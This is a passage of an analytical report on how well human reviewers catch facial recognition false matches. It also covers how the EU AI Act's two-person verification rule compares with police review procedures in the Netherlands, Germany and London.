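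The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, without a time limit. The researchers did not show them the software's decision, so automation bias could not affect the answers. A "not sure" answer counted as "different".

The table shows how many false matches the reviewers accepted as the same person. The figures for each algorithm, and the overall figure for the middle interval, are calculated from the sensitivity and criterion values in the paper.

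| False match rate | All | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Algorithm C | Algorithm D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 6% | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 16% | 24% | 29% | 17% |

Reviewers therefore caught about 91% of the false matches in the loosest interval and 79% in the strictest. (The paper says at one point that detection "dropped by more than half", but in fact the share of errors that reviewers missed more than doubled.) Most of the change came in the strictest interval, where sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart, fell from about 1.7 to 1.24. Sensitivity was between 1.64 and 1.75 on a revised version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, for which people had helped to choose the pairs.

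Reviewers accepted only 67% of the mated pairs, even though the software had scored all of them above every false match in the test. They may have leaned towards "different" because nine of the 12 pairs showed different people. The 67% is also based on just six pairs of photographs, since the four algorithms often shared pairs, and the researchers had chosen pairs for their low scores. Reviewers would probably accept more of the mated pairs that a police system finds.

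Edakoth and colleagues argue that organisations should consider how well reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes before they buy it. The idea is sensible, but the experiment can't yet show which algorithm to choose. Each algorithm contributed three false matches in the strictest interval, so one unusually close pair of lookalikes could have made an algorithm appear much worse. Some of these matches also appeared in two algorithms' tests. With about 200 reviewers per algorithm, the researchers could measure precisely how hard those three pairs were, but not whether the algorithm's other mistakes were equally hard. The algorithms' ranking also changed with the threshold. Algorithm D's mistakes were among the harder to catch in the loosest interval and among the easier in the strictest.

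### How many errors are left after review

A stricter threshold still reduces the number of false matches that get past reviewers, even if they miss more than twice as large a share of those that remain. This is because the number of false matches falls much faster than the reviewers' performance. The next table shows the software's false match rate multiplied by the share of false matches that reviewers accepted.

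| Threshold set for a false match rate of | False matches per million comparisons | Share that reviewers accept | False matches left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.5% | 85 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 10% | about 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 21% | about 2 |

Making the threshold a hundred times stricter cuts the errors that remain after review from 85 to 2.1, a roughly 40-fold reduction. Even without review, the strictest setting in the table would produce ten false matches, far fewer than the 85 that remain after people review results from the loosest setting.

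The calculation assumes that the acceptance rate in each interval applies to every false match above the interval's lower threshold. This is roughly right, because nine in ten of those matches fall within the interval. The other tenth look even more alike, but even if reviewers accepted every pair beyond the one-in-a-million threshold, the strictest setting would still leave about 31 times fewer errors than the loosest.

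The 40-fold reduction is less certain because the researchers used the highest-scoring pairs in each interval, and reviewers would probably reject more of the typical pairs. If reviewers accepted half as many false matches at the loosest setting, and the figure for the strictest setting stayed the same, the reduction would be about 20-fold.

The most important assumption for police is that the number of comparisons stays the same. If a force makes its threshold a hundred times stricter but searches a database a hundred times larger, the software still produces 1,000 false matches. Reviewers now accept 210 of them instead of 85, so the force makes more mistakes after review even though its software is more accurate. London's watchlists have become several times longer since the trial, although its threshold has also risen.

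Review becomes less worthwhile as the software improves. Reviewers remove 915 false matches per million comparisons at the loosest setting, but only about eight at the strictest. Yet if they reject a third of the correct matches, that share is the same at both settings. If accepting a false match is as bad as rejecting a correct one, review helps only when there are fewer than about 2,800 correct matches per million comparisons at the loosest setting, or about 24 at the strictest. A force that considers a wrongful arrest much worse than a missed suspect would have reason to keep the review even when correct matches far exceed these limits.

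In this experiment, a stricter threshold caused almost no additional missed matches, because all four algorithms missed no more than 1% of pairs of images of the same person at any setting. A stricter threshold causes more missed matches on the street, as the 2023 test of the software used in London showed.

### Beyond the settings in the experiment

Live systems need much stricter thresholds than any in the experiment. An average London deployment compares about 13,000 people with about 15,500 photographs, or roughly 200 million comparisons. A false match rate of one in a million would produce about 200 false alerts. In the 2023 test, a threshold of 0.60 produced only about one false alert per 70 million comparisons, and the Metropolitan Police now use 0.64.

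Edakoth and colleagues could not test reviewers on such rare mistakes. Their photographs allowed only a little over two million comparisons per algorithm, which produced hardly any false matches rarer than one in a million. They expect reviewers to do worse on these. The London figures for 2025 are consistent with this, since officers made contact with eight of the 12 people the system wrongly flagged. But London's policy encourages officers to check a doubtful match in person, so the high rate does not prove that they could not tell the faces apart.

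Other features of police work would probably raise the 21%. The volunteers compared evenly lit, front-facing photographs with plain backgrounds, rather than faces from a street camera. They also did not know that the software had found a match. If a "same" label raised wrong acceptances by about a third, as it did in Howard and colleagues' experiment, the 21% would become about 28%. Volunteers' unsure answers counted as rejections, but officers in the London trial who were in doubt often sent someone to stop the person.

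Training should help, because the passport examiners' main strength was rejecting lookalikes, the skill that a strict threshold requires. But they worked with lists from a much older algorithm, and Edakoth and colleagues did not test examiners, so it is unclear how much of that advantage would remain when examiners review the mistakes of current software.

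## Verification by two people and Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems, will bar users from acting on many facial recognition matches until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" them. The rule applies from December 2027, and lawmakers can exempt police from it. It does not bind British or American police.

### What the rule requires

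The rule covers remote biometric identification, which *Recital 17* defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. This includes live cameras in a street and many database searches, such as the European Commission's example of using a security camera image to search a database of pictures from the internet. The definition excludes a camera at a stadium entrance that people must step in front of.

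The current text of *Article 14* from the European Commission requires both reviewers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority", but sets no minimum score on a face-matching test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that a checklist, which might ask whether staff have had adequate training, would be simple to use but might not reduce the risks. Australian passport review staff, who had some training, were no more accurate than untrained people, so two such reviewers could satisfy a checklist and still miss many errors.

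Article 14(5) does not define "separately". It seems to require each person to compare the faces, so a supervisor who only signs a colleague's report would not count as the second reviewer. But it does not expressly forbid telling the second reviewer what the first one decided.

The exemption covers systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, if EU or national law considers the two-person requirement "disproportionate". It has to come from legislation, so a police force cannot exempt itself. It is unclear whether any member state has used the exemption.

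The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), a German interior ministry draft law, would let the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) compare a suspect's photograph with pictures from the internet. Germany could have used the draft to exempt these searches from the two-person rule. However, the sections on them neither require a second reviewer nor declare that requirement disproportionate, so the EU rule would still apply. The draft requires special training for BKA staff who use data analysis software, but not for those who compare faces.

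The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

### Why the reviewers' independence matters

Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of false matches and 90% of correct ones, and police act only if both accept.

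| Who reviews the match | False matches accepted | Correct matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 4% | 81% |
| Two, with partly shared mistakes (correlation 0.5) | 12% | 86% |
| Two, the second always following the first | 20% | 90% |

If each reviewer accepts a share p of the matches and their decisions have a correlation of r, both accept a share of p² + r × p(1 − p). For false matches in the third row, where p is 0.2 and r is 0.5, that is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

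One reason two reviewers make the same mistake is that the second knows the first one's answer. In a study by Howard and colleagues, volunteers were swayed as much by a verdict that supposedly came from a person as by one from a computer. Hiding the first answer from the second reviewer removes this influence.

Separating the two reviewers does not prevent shared mistakes when the faces themselves are misleading. If one false match in five fooled everybody and the other four fooled nobody, a single reviewer would accept 20% of false matches, and requiring two or even ten reviewers to agree would not lower that figure. In a less extreme case, half the false matches might each fool 35% of reviewers and the other half 5%. A single reviewer would still accept 20% on average, but two working separately would both accept about 6%, rather than the 4% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Facial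 recognition software selects lookalikes, so some shared mistakes are likely however carefully police separate the reviewers. A second photograph of the candidate or a clearer frame from the video would probably help more than a third reviewer looking at the same two pictures.

Requiring a second reviewer also means police miss more correct matches. In the table, one reviewer misses 10% of them and two independent reviewers miss 19%. Police could compensate by asking each reviewer to accept a weaker resemblance. Suppose a reviewer working alone accepts 84% of correct matches and 16% of false ones, and a more lenient standard would raise these rates to 93% and 31%. Two independent reviewers using the lenient standard would both accept about 86% of correct matches and 10% of false ones, so together they would accept more correct matches and fewer false ones than one reviewer using the stricter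 standard.

Verification by two people could fail badly if the reviewers are not independent. People may become more lenient anyway when they know that a colleague will also check the match. If the first reviewer is more lenient and the second copies the first's decision, the pair will accept 31% of the false matches, almost twice as many as one careful person alone.

### Averaging instead of agreeing

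Studies of combined judgements often average people's answers instead of requiring two people to agree. Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, averaged professional facial examiners' ratings of the same difficult pairs of faces. The averages were considerably more accurate than individual examiners' ratings. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm worked better than combining two examiners. The Nederlands Forensisch Instituut (2022), the Dutch forensic laboratory, also says several studies have found a clear benefit from combining human and software judgements.

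An average reflects how sure each person is. On a scale from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same), ratings of +3 and −1 average +1, which favours a match. Under the EU rule, the second person's mild doubt would block the match. The rule therefore protects innocent people more than averaging would, but the experiment's gain in accuracy does not directly apply to the rule.

Police also cannot simply count the algorithm as another independent opinion on a database match, because its score determined which face the reviewer saw.

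### How Dutch police separate their reviewers

The Dutch police use a database search system called CATCH. Their procedure, described in Politie's *Vakbijlage Gelaatsvergelijking* (2024), goes further than Article 14(5) because at least three experts must accept a match.

The first expert looks through the candidate list and sees only faces and reference numbers, not names, home addresses or arrest details. This avoids the problem in South Wales, where operators who were unsure about a face looked up the person's police record. If the expert finds a possible match, two other experts compare the faces independently, without the first expert's involvement. They assess individual features, record similarities and differences, and each choose one of five conclusions. According to the Algorithm Register's *CATCH (Central Automatic TeChnology for Recognition of Persons)*, the experts do not know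 which case they are working on, cannot see each other's results and do not know who else is reviewing it.

When the two conclusions are close but not identical, the police record the more cautious one. If one expert sees "indications" that the pictures show the same person and the other sees "many indications", they record "indications". If one leans towards the same person and the other finds many signs of different people, they record that the match can be neither confirmed nor excluded. Larger disagreements go to a manager or senior specialist, who checks whether someone failed to follow the procedure. If so, two new experts start again. In the London trial, by contrast, a split opinion in the van led to a stop.

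The comparison report gives the experts' joint conclusion, so a detective who reads that a match can be neither confirmed nor excluded may not realise that one expert saw strong signs that the images showed two different people.

If the first expert finds nobody, the Dutch police also have a second expert repeat the procedure without using the first one's assessment. If the invented reviewers from the table made unrelated mistakes, three of them would all accept the culprit 73% of the time and a given lookalike 0.8% of the time. Repeating unsuccessful searches would raise these figures to about 80% and 1.4%. Police would therefore find many of the culprits they had missed because of the extra reviewers, while still accepting far fewer lookalikes than a single reviewer would.

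Politie's *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2023* gives the results of the searches.

| Pictures submitted to CATCH | Total | Suitable to search | Person recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch investigations, 2022 | 1,098 | 631 | 130 (21% of suitable) |
| Dutch investigations, 2023 | 1,693 | 1,033 | 424 (41%) |
| Foreign investigations, 2023 | 160 | 139 | 8 (6%) |

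Like the counts from South Wales and London, these show what reviewers decided, not whether they were right. The foreign cases allow a rough check, though, because most of those suspects were probably not in the Dutch database, which holds photographs of about 869,000 suspects and convicted people. The reviewers therefore mostly saw lists that did not include the suspect. Even if all eight recognitions were mistakes, the procedure produced a wrong name in only about 6% of these searches.

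If Dutch searches had the same error rate when the culprit was missing from the database, at most about 9% of the 424 recognitions would be mistakes of this kind. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 139 searches, and the foreign pictures may have been easier or harder to judge. The police could provide much better evidence by publishing how often the two later experts reject the first expert's choice.

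### Two experts in Germany, for now

At least two photographic experts check the results of searches in the BKA's system, according to *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police* (2026). It is unclear whether they see each other's conclusions. Experts at state police forces and the Federal Police must complete a ten-week BKA course before they can use the system independently. This is far more than the two hours of software training in South Wales.

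In 2025, criminal investigation departments ran 313,500 searches, up from 121,000 the year before, and identified 1,833 people. Some searches may be counted more than once. The departments also received about 22,000 weaker "investigative leads", where there was a similarity but no direct hit. Police might argue that these leads are not "identifications" and so fall outside the EU rule requiring confirmation by two people, even though a lead could still cause a detective to investigate the wrong person.

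Holger Münch, the BKA's president, thinks the software has made the manual check unnecessary. According to *New police technology in Germany unleashed* (2024), he said the check would continue only because of the AI Act. The BKA planned to move 50 people out of manual checking by the end of 2026, almost a year before the postponed rule applies.

The BKA puts the new system's error rate below 1%, but that is not enough to show that the results can go unchecked. Errors in 1% of 313,500 searches would mean about 3,100 errors, more than the number of people identified. If the rate instead measures how often the software misses someone who is in the database, it doesn't cover the lookalikes the software returns for someone who isn't.

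### Seconds for a second opinion

Police can reasonably object that the person may disappear while a second reviewer decides on a live alert. If two reviewers each need ten seconds and work one after the other, someone walking at a normal pace will have gone 28 metres. If both see the alert at once on separate screens, the distance is 14 metres. Reviewing at the same time also prevents the second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer. Officers could follow the person during those seconds without stopping them, if radio messages made clear whether to follow or stop, as Fussey and Murray recommended.

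A police force might prefer to count the officer on the street as the second reviewer, much as South Wales Police pointed to the street officer's own assessment in the Bridges case. This would satisfy Article 14(5) only if the officer compared the pictures before acting. An officer who stops someone after hearing that the van has a match, and only then checks their identity, has already acted on the match.

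Police in Frankfurt began piloting live facial recognition in July 2025. Board members of an advice centre for sex workers are suing over the pilot, saying that the cameras outside the centre could deter people from seeking help. Their pleading, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026), argues that the state's police law lacks sufficiently detailed rules on human oversight. It states that officers choose the similarity threshold themselves and make the final assessment of each match.

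Lost matches are a stronger objection to the rule than lost time. London has roughly 2,000 alerts a year, about 12 of them false. If its officers performed like the invented reviewers in the table, requiring a second independent confirmation would prevent about two more wrong stops a year, but officers would also let about 180 more people on the watchlist walk past. A government could reasonably call the requirement disproportionate when a mistake leads to a short identity check. It would be harder to justify the same exception for database searches, where reviewers have time to work separately and a false match can lead to an arrest at home.
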